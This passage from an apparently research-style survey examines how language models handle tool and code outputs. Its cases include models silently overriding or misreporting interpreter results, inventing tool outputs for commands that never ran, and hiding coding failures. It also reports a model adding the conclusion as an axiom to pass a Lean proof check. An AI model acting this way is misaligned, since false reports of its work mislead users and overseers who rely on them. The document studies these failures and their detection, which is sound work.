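Six models passed on 40.2 percent of altered numbers when they came from the executor, but only 1.8 percent when the same numbers came from the user's message. The two set-ups also differ in other ways, including whether the model had a tool at all, but the gap is very large. On 871 of the harder word problems that Gao and colleagues built, seven models passed on 21.5 percent. The newest and strongest models in the study, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, took only the search test, where they passed on about half of the false answers.

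Suppose that an interpreter misreports a number once in a thousand runs, far more often than a real one does, and that a model gets 85 percent of these sums right by itself. When they disagree, the interpreter is over 170 times as likely to be right as the model. Deferring to the interpreter is therefore sensible rather than overreliance, except where the model can see that the output is impossible, such as a negative product of two positive numbers. Yang and colleagues' results for reversed signs suggest that models make this exception most of the time.

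The argument doesn't apply when the program itself is wrong. Python will reliably compute a wrong formula, so the model's disagreement with the result deserves more weight in that case. Yang and colleagues tampered with the output but not the programs, so their experiment does not test whether models catch their own mistakes in translating a question into code. The case for letting the model overrule the program rests mainly on those mistakes, and there is less evidence about them.

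Prompts help a little. Telling six models to verify suspicious results with further tool calls cut the rate from 40.2 to 30.4 percent, and accuracy with honest outputs stayed above 99 percent. But Kraishan found that asking the agent to check each result made no difference to how often it noticed a fault. Yang and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could detect altered outputs almost without error from three models' internal activity, although the models often didn't act on that information.

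### Recovery and silence

A model can still reach the right answer after a wrong tool output early in the loop. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. The researchers took runs in which a model had answered correctly, replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, and let the run continue with unaltered tools. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of alteration. The model still answered correctly in 87.5 percent of the runs they judged. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the condition, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71 to 78 percent.

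This is the best result for the view, but the conditions were favourable. The models had already answered every question correctly once, only one output was false, and all later tool calls returned accurate results. *Don't Blindly Trust It (2026)* shows how much the last condition matters. Agents could recover from an early false result if later calls returned clean evidence, but they did worse than with no tool feedback when the misleading results continued. A wrong program resembles the second case because it gives the same wrong output however often the model runs it, so the clean evidence has to come from a different program or from the model's own reasoning.

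*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* also examines what the models told the reader. In 54.8 percent of the judged runs, the model reached the right answer without acknowledging that earlier evidence had been wrong. In another 32.7 percent, it was right and did acknowledge this. Models often noticed when evidence was missing or plainly irrelevant, but usually not when it was fluent and wrong. In some of the runs with a right answer and no acknowledgment, the model may therefore never have noticed a conflict and may have found the answer another way.

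Whether the model discloses an override matters to the reader even when the answer is the same. If the bakery program wrongly prints 62 and the model answers 74, an explanation that the program printed 62 because it subtracted the returned loaves lets the reader check that line and agree. Without the explanation, a reader who knows that code ran will assume the interpreter produced 74. Disclosure matters even more when the model is wrong, and Xu and colleagues and *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning (2025)* both found cases where the model was wrong and the code had been right. If the model rejects a correct 74 in favour of 62 and discloses the change, the reader can catch the error.

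The model can often correct the program, run it again and report the new output instead of overriding the old one, which leaves a record that the reader can check. This is better whenever the fault is in the code, although a model already committed to 74 could keep editing the program until it prints 74. Overrides are hard to avoid when the interpreter is unreliable or when the program answers a slightly different question from the one the reader asked.

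Current models are rarely open about such conflicts. In Yang and colleagues' code executor test, only 119 of 7,520 answers that passed on an altered number, or 1.6 percent, warned the user, and 74 of those warnings came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Some of the other models had apparently noticed a problem. Qwen3-30B-Think mentioned a conflict in its reasoning in 87.9 percent of the runs where it passed on an altered number, and mentioned the correct value in 73.0 percent. It warned the user in none of them. (The count of conflicts includes remarks about matters such as rounding, so not all of them concern the altered number.)

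*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) restarted 12 models from points where an agent had just made a mistake, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. In the telecom and banking tasks, a recovery counted as complete only if the agent fixed the mistake and told the simulated customer about it. Without help, the best model completed only 16 percent of recoveries across all the benchmark's environments, but the failures include cases where the model did not fix the mistake, so the figure does not show how often models kept silent.

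## The case that running a program does not show how the answer was reached

Some people want the program's output to be the answer, and others want the model to weigh it. Both assume that the program had a part in producing the answer. The third view questions that assumption, and the question from *PAL* in which Olivia buys bagels and has $8 left shows why. Suppose a program sets `money` to 23, `bagels` to 5 and `price` to 3, and then ends with one of these lines:

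- `answer = money - bagels * price`
- `answer = 8`
- `answer = bagels + price`

The subtraction does the same calculation as the program Gao and colleagues wrote for this question. The constant computes nothing. The addition makes no sense, because it adds a number of bagels to a price in dollars, but 5 + 3 equals 8. A model that had already reached 8 could produce that step because it gives 8.

Python returns 8 in all three cases. If the stated answer is "$8", it matches the output every time, so the match cannot show which program calculated the answer.

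A model that already has an answer can nearly always write a program that prints it. We would therefore expect a matching output whether the answer came from the program or the program came from the answer, so a match does not favour either explanation. Figures from Amonkar and colleagues support this argument. They looked at cases where a model had written a complete answer in prose before its program. Of the programs that computed the answer afresh, 1,027 of 1,174 printed exactly the prose answer, compared with 44 of 45 hard-coded programs, so a match was slightly more common when the program had computed nothing.

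The same problem arises with reasoning in prose. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) notes that a consistent chain of thought does not by itself show whether the model reasoned step by step or made up the explanation afterwards. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label over 1,000 chains of thought from four models. Of the 790 that ended in a correct answer, the experts judged 185 (23 percent) unfaithful. That figure is an estimate, since the experts had to rely on visible signs such as skipped steps.

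In the hardest case, the model works out the 8 first and then writes the same subtraction program. The program's text and output are identical to the original's.

### An older argument about selected evidence

Researchers had this argument about two-part text classifiers before program-aided answers existed. A selector picked words from, say, a film review, and a predictor saw only those words and decided whether the review was positive. Researchers accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably saw nothing else. Faithful CoT relies on similar reasoning, since the solver sees only the program.

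Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, pointed out that the selector reads the whole text and can therefore make the decision itself. It could highlight words near the beginning of a positive review and near the end of a negative one, and the predictor could learn to use the position and ignore the words. They called this a Trojan explanation. To test whether this was possible in practice, they trained a new classifier on only the positions of the highlights, with the words removed. On the highlights from one existing system, it classified 69.1 percent of film reviews correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They noted that this doesn't prove the original predictor used the signal, although nothing prevented it from doing so.

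They also described a subtler failure, the dominant selector. For example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews and predicts a negative verdict from it, but it highlights "disappointed", the word a person would have chosen. The predictor receives "disappointed" and returns "negative". The highlighted word does lead to the verdict, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have reversed it, because the selector had already made a prediction before choosing what to highlight.

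In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) let a selector pass only one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit to a predictor, which still named the right digit 96.0 percent of the time. One pixel can't show what a digit looks like, but the selector was classifying the whole image and using its choice of pixel as a code for the digit, which is easy with 784 pixels and only ten digits. They then trained a separate evaluator on randomly chosen pixels so that it could not learn the code. Given the same selected pixels, the evaluator was right 11.4 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

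For program-aided answers, the model takes the place of the selector and the interpreter takes the place of the predictor. This removes part of the problem, because Python's meaning is fixed in advance and the two cannot develop a private code. If the model types the answer into the program, the reader can see it. But a dominant selector is still possible, because the model can decide on an answer first and then write a plausible program that returns it. The interpreter also doesn't measure how well the evidence supports the verdict, as Jethani and colleagues' evaluator did. Python will run `bagels + price` whether or not it has anything to do with Olivia's money.

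### Why the origin of a program might not matter

The natural reply is that someone checking a program doesn't need to care how the model found it. A mathematician may guess a result and work backwards from it, and the finished proof is still a proof if every step follows. Likewise, `money - bagels * price` answers the question about Olivia whether the model wrote it before or after thinking of 8.

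Jacovi and Goldberg proposed a somewhat similar remedy. The model openly decides first, from the full text, and then selects words that support the decision. Software then checks that the model reaches the same decision from those words alone. The highlighted words are now presented only as support for the decision, and other parts of the text may also have influenced it. The equivalent for Olivia's question would be to tell the reader that the model had already answered 8 and wrote the program as a check.

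Philosophers of science have long argued over a similar question, whether evidence supports a theory less if the theorist built the theory to fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the debate back to the nineteenth century. Ronald Giere argued that facts used to build a hypothesis cannot support it, because they could not have refuted it. Colin Howson answered that a hypothesis has a fixed content, which the facts either fit or don't, whatever the theorist had in mind. John Maynard Keynes had already called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". The reply about programs is consistent with Howson's and Keynes's view.

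On an intermediate view, the history of a theory has no value in itself but can be a sign of something that does. In Patrick Maher's example, a coin is tossed 100 times. One person watches the first 99 tosses, recites the results and adds that the last will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results in advance, including heads for the last, and turns out to be right about the first 99. The second person's forecast for the last toss seems much more credible, because getting the first 99 right suggests a reliable method.

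Nobody in Maher's example can inspect the method, so they can judge it only by its track record. A program's method is written out, so a reader who can judge every line learns nothing more about whether the answer is right from knowing when the model wrote it. Readers who can't judge the lines are closer to the position of someone listening to the coin forecaster.

### Where the reply holds and where it weakens

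The reply works best for formal proofs. Lean, a proof-checking program, verifies each step of a proof, so the proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. But Lean takes the axioms, the starting assumptions, as given. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate 303 logic problems from English into Lean and prove the conclusions. The researchers found no systematic cheating when a model wrote the axioms and the proof together, even when the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

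Kim and colleagues then split the task, fixing the axioms before the model wrote the proof. GPT-5 added new axioms in 107 of 909 runs, although the prompt told it not to. In 59 of the 105 cases they classified, the new axiom was the conclusion itself, much as a program can hard-code its result with `answer = 8`. This is easy to catch by comparing the axioms before and after the model writes the proof.

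DeepSeek-R1 made a mistake that was harder to catch. One problem gave the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and the conclusion that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule connecting Tokyo to the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as if it already stated the conclusion, after noting in its reasoning that this would make the theorem trivial. Lean accepted the proof, and the language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge missed the substitution. A person could have spotted it, but only by reading the axioms and comparing that one with the English sentence.

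Running a program is weaker evidence of how the answer was reached when the program contains constants that the reader can't check. Anyone can check 23, 5 and 3 against Olivia's question. But one of Lyu and colleagues' examples asks whether a pear would sink in water, and the program compares two densities that the model supplied. Any pear density below that of water gives the answer "no". If the model was already going to answer "no", it could have supplied any such density to match, and a reader who doesn't know the density of a pear couldn't tell whether it had.

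Unexplained choices cause similar trouble. *Know Your Limits* (2026) describes a model that, when translating a legal text into formal logic, added permissions, obligations to return things and survival clauses that were not in the text. Even a program with no invented content can hide a decision. For example, a model might rank job applicants with a program that gives experience a weight of 0.6 and test scores a weight of 0.4. Every line may be readable and the arithmetic right, but if equal weights would have put someone else first, it matters a great deal whether the model chose the weights before or after it chose the applicant.

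Some choices made to fit an answer are harmless, however. Most of the steered programs that Amonkar and colleagues found were for planning a day of meetings with several friends. These programs still checked every constraint, so the order in which they tried the friends could only affect which valid plan came out. Programs with decisions written into them did much worse. When the prose answer was wrong, none of the 19 hard-coded programs and only one of the 13 partly fixed ones was right, compared with 32 percent of the 84 that computed the answer from scratch.

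As a rough calculation, suppose the prose answer is right 80 percent of the time and a reader sees only that the program's answer matches it. In Amonkar and colleagues' data, programs were correct at least 93 percent of the time when the prose answer was, and 37 of the 84 fresh computations (44 percent) repeated a wrong prose answer. If a fresh program reproduces right and wrong answers at about those rates, a match raises the chance that the answer is right to 0.744 / (0.744 + 0.088), or about 89 percent. A match with a hard-coded program leaves it at 80 percent. A program's origin therefore matters to someone who can't read it, because it determines whether the program could have disagreed with the model.

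A long text can put any reader in that position. Amonkar and colleagues used a language model to sort their 2,000 cases because the prose passages were too long and too numerous to label by hand. The model's labels for the programs matched the reference labels in 57 of 60 cases, which is good, but checking by a second model is different from a reader judging every line.

### Tests that each side would accept

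Defenders of the reply would want to rerun the program on changed inputs, since a program that solves the problem should also solve slightly different versions of it.

| Change to the question | Right answer | `money - bagels * price` | `8` | `bagels + price` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Bagels cost $4 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Olivia starts with $30 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 8 |
| Three bagels at $5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

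Either of the middle two changes exposes the constant and the addition. The last change exposes neither, so the choice of inputs matters. Someone also has to know the right answer for each input.

The method catches real shortcuts. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that a small model trained on coding tasks often stored the expected answers in a lookup table, which passed the tests the model could see but failed hidden ones. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models for a general rule about which trains go east, then renamed the trains and their cars and checked the rule again. General rules still worked, but lists of particular trains failed. Some of GPT-5's lists were written to look like general rules, so they would be hard to catch by reading.

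People who hold the third view would object that the subtraction passes every row even if the model's answer does not depend on it. They would instead change the program or its output and check whether the answer changes, much as *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut chains of thought short or added mistakes to them. But this test can pass a program that does no calculation. If software shows the output directly to the reader, `answer = 8` passes, as does `print(74)` in the bakery example.

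Amonkar and colleagues replaced the values in scheduling problems with placeholders, and the program received the real values only when it ran. For Olivia's question, the model would see names in place of 23, 5 and 3, so it could not work out 8 beforehand. With placeholders, the model did some of the solving in prose in 15 percent of cases, down from 94 percent, and accuracy did not fall. They used placeholders on only two kinds of scheduling task, where the values are easy to separate from the rest of the problem. The method would not help with the pear example, where the model has to supply the values itself.

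## How often the stated answer differs from the program's output, and why

Agreement is the easiest of the three properties to measure, and Xu and colleagues checked it in more than 32,000 answers to mathematics problems. They report results for four small open models: ToRL-7B, VerlTool-7B, SimpleTIR-7B and one that Bai and colleagues trained. All four are based on Qwen2.5-7B and learned through reinforcement learning to write and run Python while they reason.

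### An audit of 32,000 answers

Xu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the reasoning in each response contradicted the program's output. The judge received the question, the reference answer with a worked solution, the tested model's whole response and its final answer. It chose one of three labels: no contradiction, a contradiction where the tested model went with its reasoning, or a contradiction where it went with the output.

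Between 40 and 60 percent of the wrong answers contained a contradiction. In over half of the conflicts, the model kept its own result. Xu and colleagues then found that wrong answers in which the program had returned the right result, a failure they call "Tool Ignored", made up at least 15 percent of the errors for every model on each of four datasets.

The paper's main example is the problem about the curve y = x²/2 − 9 mentioned earlier. The squared distance from the origin to a point on the curve is x² + (x²/2 − 9)². With u = x², this is u²/4 − 8u + 81, which has a minimum of 17 at u = 16. The model worked out 18 in prose and wrote that it would verify this with Python. The program printed 17.0000000000000. The model then redid the calculation in prose, got 18 again, and kept that answer, writing that "the manual calculation was correct after all".

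In another case, the model had to find the number of sides of a convex polygon, given that all but one of its interior angles add up to 1070°. The program returned 8. The angles of an eight-sided polygon add up to 1080°, which leaves 10° for the missing angle. The model suspected a mistake and rechecked. It found that a missing angle of 10° was valid, which confirmed the program's answer, but it then answered 12. With twelve sides, the missing angle would have to be 730°.

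The 15 percent is a share of errors, so how much it matters in practice depends on how often a model is wrong. In later experiments by Xu and colleagues, ToRL-7B solved 82.2 percent of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition-style questions, and 33.5 percent of those in Minerva, a harder set of quantitative problems. If its accuracy in the audit was similar, it ignored a correct output in at least 2.7 percent of all its answers on MATH-500 and at least 10 percent on Minerva.

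### What the audit can't tell

The judge is the weakest part of the audit. Xu and colleagues do not name which model they used as the judge or report comparing its labels with a person's. It was given the right answer before it read each response, so it may have looked harder for mistakes in responses with wrong answers. It also had to give each response a single label, even when the response contained several programs with different outputs. A response in which the model printed a wrong number because of a typo and then fixed the program might count as having a conflict.

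The prompt for "Tool Ignored" has a different weakness. It asks whether the program's result was correct, but not what the model did with it. When the output was right and the final answer is wrong, the audit treats the output as ignored. That is usually a fair inference, but the model may instead have accepted the output and made a mistake while turning it into the final answer.

Looking mainly at wrong answers creates a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know whether models should trust their programs more. When a model and its program disagree, four things can happen:

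| | The model follows the output | The model keeps its own result |
|---|---|---|
| The output is right | right answer | wrong answer ("Tool Ignored") |
| The output is wrong | wrong answer | right answer, if the model's result is right |

Counting only wrong answers misses the cases where a model correctly rejects its program's output. Suppose a model's own result conflicts with its program's output in 300 cases, each is right in half of them, and the model always states its own result. An audit of its errors would find the 150 correct outputs it ignored but none of the 150 wrong outputs it rejected. Always following the program would have given the same number of right answers. Xu and colleagues also counted conflicts among right answers, but the percentages they emphasize all concern wrong answers.

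The audit shows that these models often contradict their own programs, and that a substantial part of those contradictions are mistakes. It also qualifies Bai and colleagues' conclusion that their own model tends to accept the result of working code without further checks. The two findings can both be true if the model accepts an output when it has nothing to compare it with but resists one when it has already written down a different answer.

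### A confidence score on the code

Xu and colleagues' remedy is called Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration. It requires no training. Software watches the model's text as it appears, and when the model has finished a program, the software pauses it and computes a score for the code:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the program, and pᵢ is the highest probability the model gave to any token at position i. The score is a geometric mean, so one very uncertain token lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. A 51-token program with 50 tokens at a probability of 0.99 and one at 0.2 scores 0.959.

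If C is at least 0.96, the software inserts a first-person statement into the model's reasoning that it has great confidence in the code and should believe the result. If C is lower, the software instead inserts an instruction to consider improving the code or changing the line of reasoning. In the two examples above, the programs scored 0.974 and 0.968, just over the threshold, and the model gave the right answers, 17 and 8, after the software added the statement.

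The score is based on the idea that a model writes code less confidently when it hasn't thought the problem through. Xu and colleagues tested this with a separate model trained to grade steps of reasoning, and the grades for the reasoning before a program rose with the program's score. But the score measures how predictable the code was to the model that wrote it. If a model misreads the bakery question as requiring it to subtract the returned loaves, it could write the wrong minus sign with high confidence, and under the remedy it would then accept the 62.

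The remedy raised average accuracy for all eight models Xu and colleagues tested, by 4.1 to 7.5 points. The averages give equal weight to five datasets of very different sizes. The table shows the gains in percentage points for three of the models.

| Model | MATH-500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToRL-7B | 2.6 | 10.3 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
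| SimpleTIR-7B | 1.1 | 16.6 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| ReTool-32B | 2.8 | 6.3 | 2.4 | 13.4 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

For the smaller models, much of the gain came from Minerva. ReTool-32B had the largest average gain, mostly from two school competitions, AIME and AMC. The AIME set has 30 problems, and the AMC scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 problems, so the gains on the two sets amount to about nine problems. Gains of one to three points were more typical on the larger sets.

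These gains also provide a rough check on the audit. If ToRL-7B ignored a correct output in at least 2.7 percent of its answers on MATH-500 and 10 percent on Minerva, a remedy that always worked should add at least that many points. The actual remedy added 2.6 and 10.3. On OlympiadBench the same calculation predicts a gain of at least 7.5 points, but the remedy added 2.5. Either the remedy failed more often there or the judge overcounted the ignored outputs. Xu and colleagues say the models sometimes disregarded the inserted sentence as well.

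Their test of the threshold bears on the older dispute about whether the program's output should simply be the answer. Accuracy was steady for thresholds between 0.93 and 0.98. When they set the threshold so low that the model trusted every output, accuracy fell markedly, so always following the program was worse than following it selectively, at least for these models. Part of that drop may have occurred because the sentence inserted in those cases also pushes the model to answer straight away, even when the program has computed only an intermediate step. Accuracy also fell with a very high threshold, when the model got the sentence of doubt every time.

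### When the tool contradicts what a model remembers

In Xu and colleagues' examples, the model had already written out its own answer. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) instead tests conflicts between a tool's result and what the model probably learned in training. Its 1,000 tasks cover finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, such as one that looks up a share price, and the tool is a stand-in whose result Soni chose to contradict what the model is likely to expect. For example, it might return a price of $247.83 when the training data suggest about $180. The other 250 tasks are controls that a model should answer without a tool, such as explaining a financial term.

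The model first decides whether to call a tool. If it does, it receives the prepared result and must write its answer with no further calls. A set of fixed rules and two language-model judges then label the response, and the majority label is used. On tasks that need a tool, a response can be correct, skip the tool, ignore the result, or invent details that the tool did not return.

Nineteen models completed the benchmark. The last column of this table, calculated from Soni's figures, gives, among tasks where the model called a tool, the share in which it ignored the result.

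| Model | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Invented details | Ignored, if called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 7.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 14.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 38.3% |

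Every model except Llama-3.1-8B failed much more often by skipping the tool than by ignoring its result. The controls show that a model that often calls a tool doesn't necessarily rely on it. The two Llama models called a tool on 78 and 98 percent of the questions that didn't need one, more than any other model, and they were also the most likely to ignore the result.

Outside the Llama family, the models ignored a result in fewer than one in thirteen of the tasks where they had called a tool, whereas the models in Xu and colleagues' audit kept their own result in over half of the conflicts. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen2.5-7B, a close relative of the audited models, ignored a result in only 7 percent of tasks. The instructions may explain some of it. Soni's prompt calls the tool's return "ground truth" and tells the model to report it even if it seems inconsistent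 with common knowledge. SimpleTIR's prompt tells the model that the execution result "is only auxiliary" and that it may choose not to believe it. The rest of the difference may arise because the mathematics models had often reasoned their way to an answer before any program ran, while Soni's models had at most a remembered figure.

Soni's labels are better documented than Xu and colleagues'. The two judges agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.77 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For ignored results alone, the three-way kappa was only 0.53, so differences of a point or two between models mean little. Soni added the judges because the fixed rules treat a faithful paraphrase as a failure if it doesn't contain the expected string.

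Whether a model is wrong to ignore a result depends on the tool. Yang and colleagues counted it as an error when a model passed on an altered number, and Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, found that altered tool outputs were the main weak point of seven models. *ToolFailBench* gives full marks for passing on an altered number. A model that scored perfectly on one kind of test by following a simple rule, such as always repeating the tool's output, would do badly on the other.

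The two can be reconciled for some questions. Share prices change daily, so a surprising price is more likely to be new than wrong, and a model should not correct it from memory. A surprising product of two numbers is worth checking, because the correct answer is fixed. By that standard, the models should trust tools most in finance, but under the fixed rules they ignored results most often there. The median across the 17 models outside the Llama family was 12.2 percent, compared with 0.7 percent in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered prices may compete with the tool's figure, but warns against attributing the gap entirely to difficulty. The medical and legal tasks are less clear-cut, because a drug reference or statute that contradicts everything a model has learned might well be a database error. For such cases, Soni's prompt reasonably requires the model to report the value first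 and then say that it looks odd.

### A model that misreported what it had read

Neither study explains what happens inside a model when its answer differs from the output it received. Anthropic, which makes Claude, examined what happened inside the model in one such case in the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document reporting the developer's tests of a new model. Automated tests had found that when a tool returned something wrong or surprising, Opus 4.6 sometimes told the user that the tool had returned the expected result.

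In the example the researchers examined, the prompt described a program and the tool returned 492. The correct answer was 491, and the model replied that the tool had returned 491.

The silent overrides described so far leave out the conflict, but here the model also made a false statement about the log. The number it gave was right, but the user got a wrong reason to believe it. If the user was testing the tool, 492 was what they needed to know, and the reply hid the bug.

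Anthropic's researchers can identify features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to appear with a particular concept. Features connected with bugs and deception were active in this episode, which at first made it seem like a lie. To investigate whether the model meant to mislead, the researchers built an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another and, ultimately, the next piece of text the model writes.

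The graph showed two competing influences. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active at the tool's result and pushed the model towards 492. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active much earlier, at the description of the program, where the model had already worked out the answer before calling the tool. When the model reported the result, it drew on both places, and the earlier one had the stronger effect. On this account, the model wrote 491 because it looked up the result in the wrong place, not because it planned to deceive anyone.

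The features connected with deception and mistakes became active again on the text after 491. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe internal activity in words. For the token after 491, its description included "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concludes that the false report came from the earlier computation, and that the model then recognised the discrepancy and interpreted its own behaviour as misleading.

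The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second, because the graph shows a specific route to 491 and activity after the number cannot have caused it. The oracle also described the assistant as trying to give "a subtly wrong answer", but 491 was the right answer to the problem and was wrong only as a report of the output. Such activity may represent that a sentence is false without being an intention to mislead. The graph also covers only one episode, and Anthropic gives no rate for the behaviour.

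If this explanation holds more widely, it would also account for the mathematics cases. A model that has already computed an answer, in its prose or only internally, can take the number it writes from either that answer or the program's output. The prompt, the model's training and the strength of the earlier computation would then determine which one it reports. A model could therefore misreport an output without intending to deceive, so asking it to be honest might not help much. Monitoring its later internal activity for misreporting might help more. Similarly, Yang and colleagues used a classifier on models' internal activity to detect altered outputs.

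A stated answer can also give the same number as the program's output while its explanation contradicts that output. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a position paper on AI systems that do science, describes 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known way of telling particles apart in a physics simulation. In 8 of them, the agent's result looked right, but the reasoning behind it broke down when conditions changed. In one group of attempts, the researchers gave the agents a partly false hint. All five agents rejected the false part based on the evidence, but one then defended its choice of measurement with physics that its own data contradicted, which a check of the numbers alone would have missed.

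### Outputs of code that never ran

In every case so far, a program or tool returned something, but a model can also write the output itself. Normally the software stops the model after each program and supplies the output. If the software fails to recognise the code, or if there is no interpreter, the model may keep writing and make up an output, because output is what usually follows a program. For the bakery question, the reader might see a correct program, an output of 74 and an answer of 74, all written by the model. The reader could tell that the program never ran only by checking the software's own log of what it ran.

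While testing models for *ToolFailBench*, Soni found that GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B made no valid tool calls on the tasks that needed one. Several of their answers still used the prescribed wording, "Per" followed by the name of a tool, and gave plausible values. For Mistral, the lack of valid calls may be partly due to the software that reads tool calls. Soni left both models out of the main comparison and counted these answers as skipped calls. The "invented details" column in the table above excludes these answers because it covers only calls that really happened.

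Larger models have done the same when a task called for a tool they did not have. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, records that earlier Claude models often invented tool calls and results, as if they had used a command line or a database. When prompts called for a missing tool, Opus 4.6 avoided inventing anything in only 26.0 percent of cases and Opus 4.5 in 35.1 percent. Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, did so in 84.8 percent, typically by saying that it lacked the tool and offering an alternative. These prompts are designed to tempt a model, so the rates don't show how often models invent tool results in ordinary use.

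The problem persisted in the next release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, describes honesty in agentic work as "markedly improved", but it labels two of its five examples of how the model falls short of human researchers "Fabrication". Within a week, *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), an independent user's page, had collected public bug reports in which users of Anthropic's coding tool said the model reported results of commands that never ran. According to one report, the model made up outputs, and even an instruction from the user, when the software had cancelled part of a batch of simultaneous tool calls. People file bug reports only when something goes wrong, so these reports can't show how often the model fabricates results. They do suggest that it does so when a result it expected is missing or empty.

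### Figures for later models

After that point, developers' own numbers are more about reports on whole pieces of work than about single outputs. The best figure is for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's reading of the system card, quotes a 4.6 percent rate of dishonest code summaries on one test, compared with 65.2 percent for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models also describes one case in which the model falsely reported testing its work end to end, and another in which it concluded from a test it never ran that it had found a security problem. Such a summary is like an invented output, because the person relying on it believes that something was executed.

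OpenAI's record over the same months looks less steady. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, includes tests for deception in coding and for how the model behaves when its search tool is broken. Later that month, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the company had scrapped the next model because it did not meet safety standards. Deceptive behaviour covers more than misreported outputs, so the cancellation is weak evidence about misreporting.

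OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) summarises press reports that OpenAI's own tests found the model twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen doesn't name the model used for comparison or give either rate. An increase from 1 to 2 percent would call for much less checking than an increase from 20 to 40 percent.

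## Whether the answer depends on the code or was settled before it

Researchers test whether an answer depends on the program by changing the program or its output while keeping the question the same, then checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

### Two paths to the answer

When a model writes the final answer itself, it can get there from the question in two ways:

- q → a, the direct path, in which the model recalls the answer or works it out without the program;
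- q → c → o → a, the path through the program and its output.

A model that can do the bakery sum in its head has both paths open, and both lead to 74. Replacing the output with 81, as in the earlier example, makes them lead to different answers. Repeating this over many questions gives a rate of dependence:

D = (answers that match the altered output) / (runs with an altered output).

Some researchers count how often the answer changes at all. That is easier to measure but harder to interpret, because a model may give different answers on two runs with the same input.

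Experimenters can also remove the output to test whether the model needs it, but if both paths lead to 74, the answer will stay the same even if the model normally relies on the program. Replacing the output with a false one makes the paths disagree, but a careful model may notice that the output is false and reject it. The direct path can determine the answer even when the model is only supposed to quote the output, as when Opus 4.6 reported 491 after the tool had returned 492.

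### Editing the steps in between

In the experiments by Somov and colleagues described earlier, a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into a decision, so each edit to the structure has one correct result. One of their four tasks resembles running a program. The model receives a short Python function and an input, writes the value of each variable after each step, and states what the function returns. The experimenters then change one value in this trace and ask for the answer again.

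Suppose the function doubles its input and adds 1. For an input of 3, the trace is 6, then 7. If the experimenters change the 6 to 8, the answer that follows from the trace is 9, but a model that recomputes the answer from the function will still output 7.

| Model | Answer matches its own trace | Answer matches the edited trace | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 26% | 26% | 13% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 55% | 35% | 30% |
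| Qwen-3 32B | 66% | 27% | 24% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74% | 17% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 60% | 47% | 43% |

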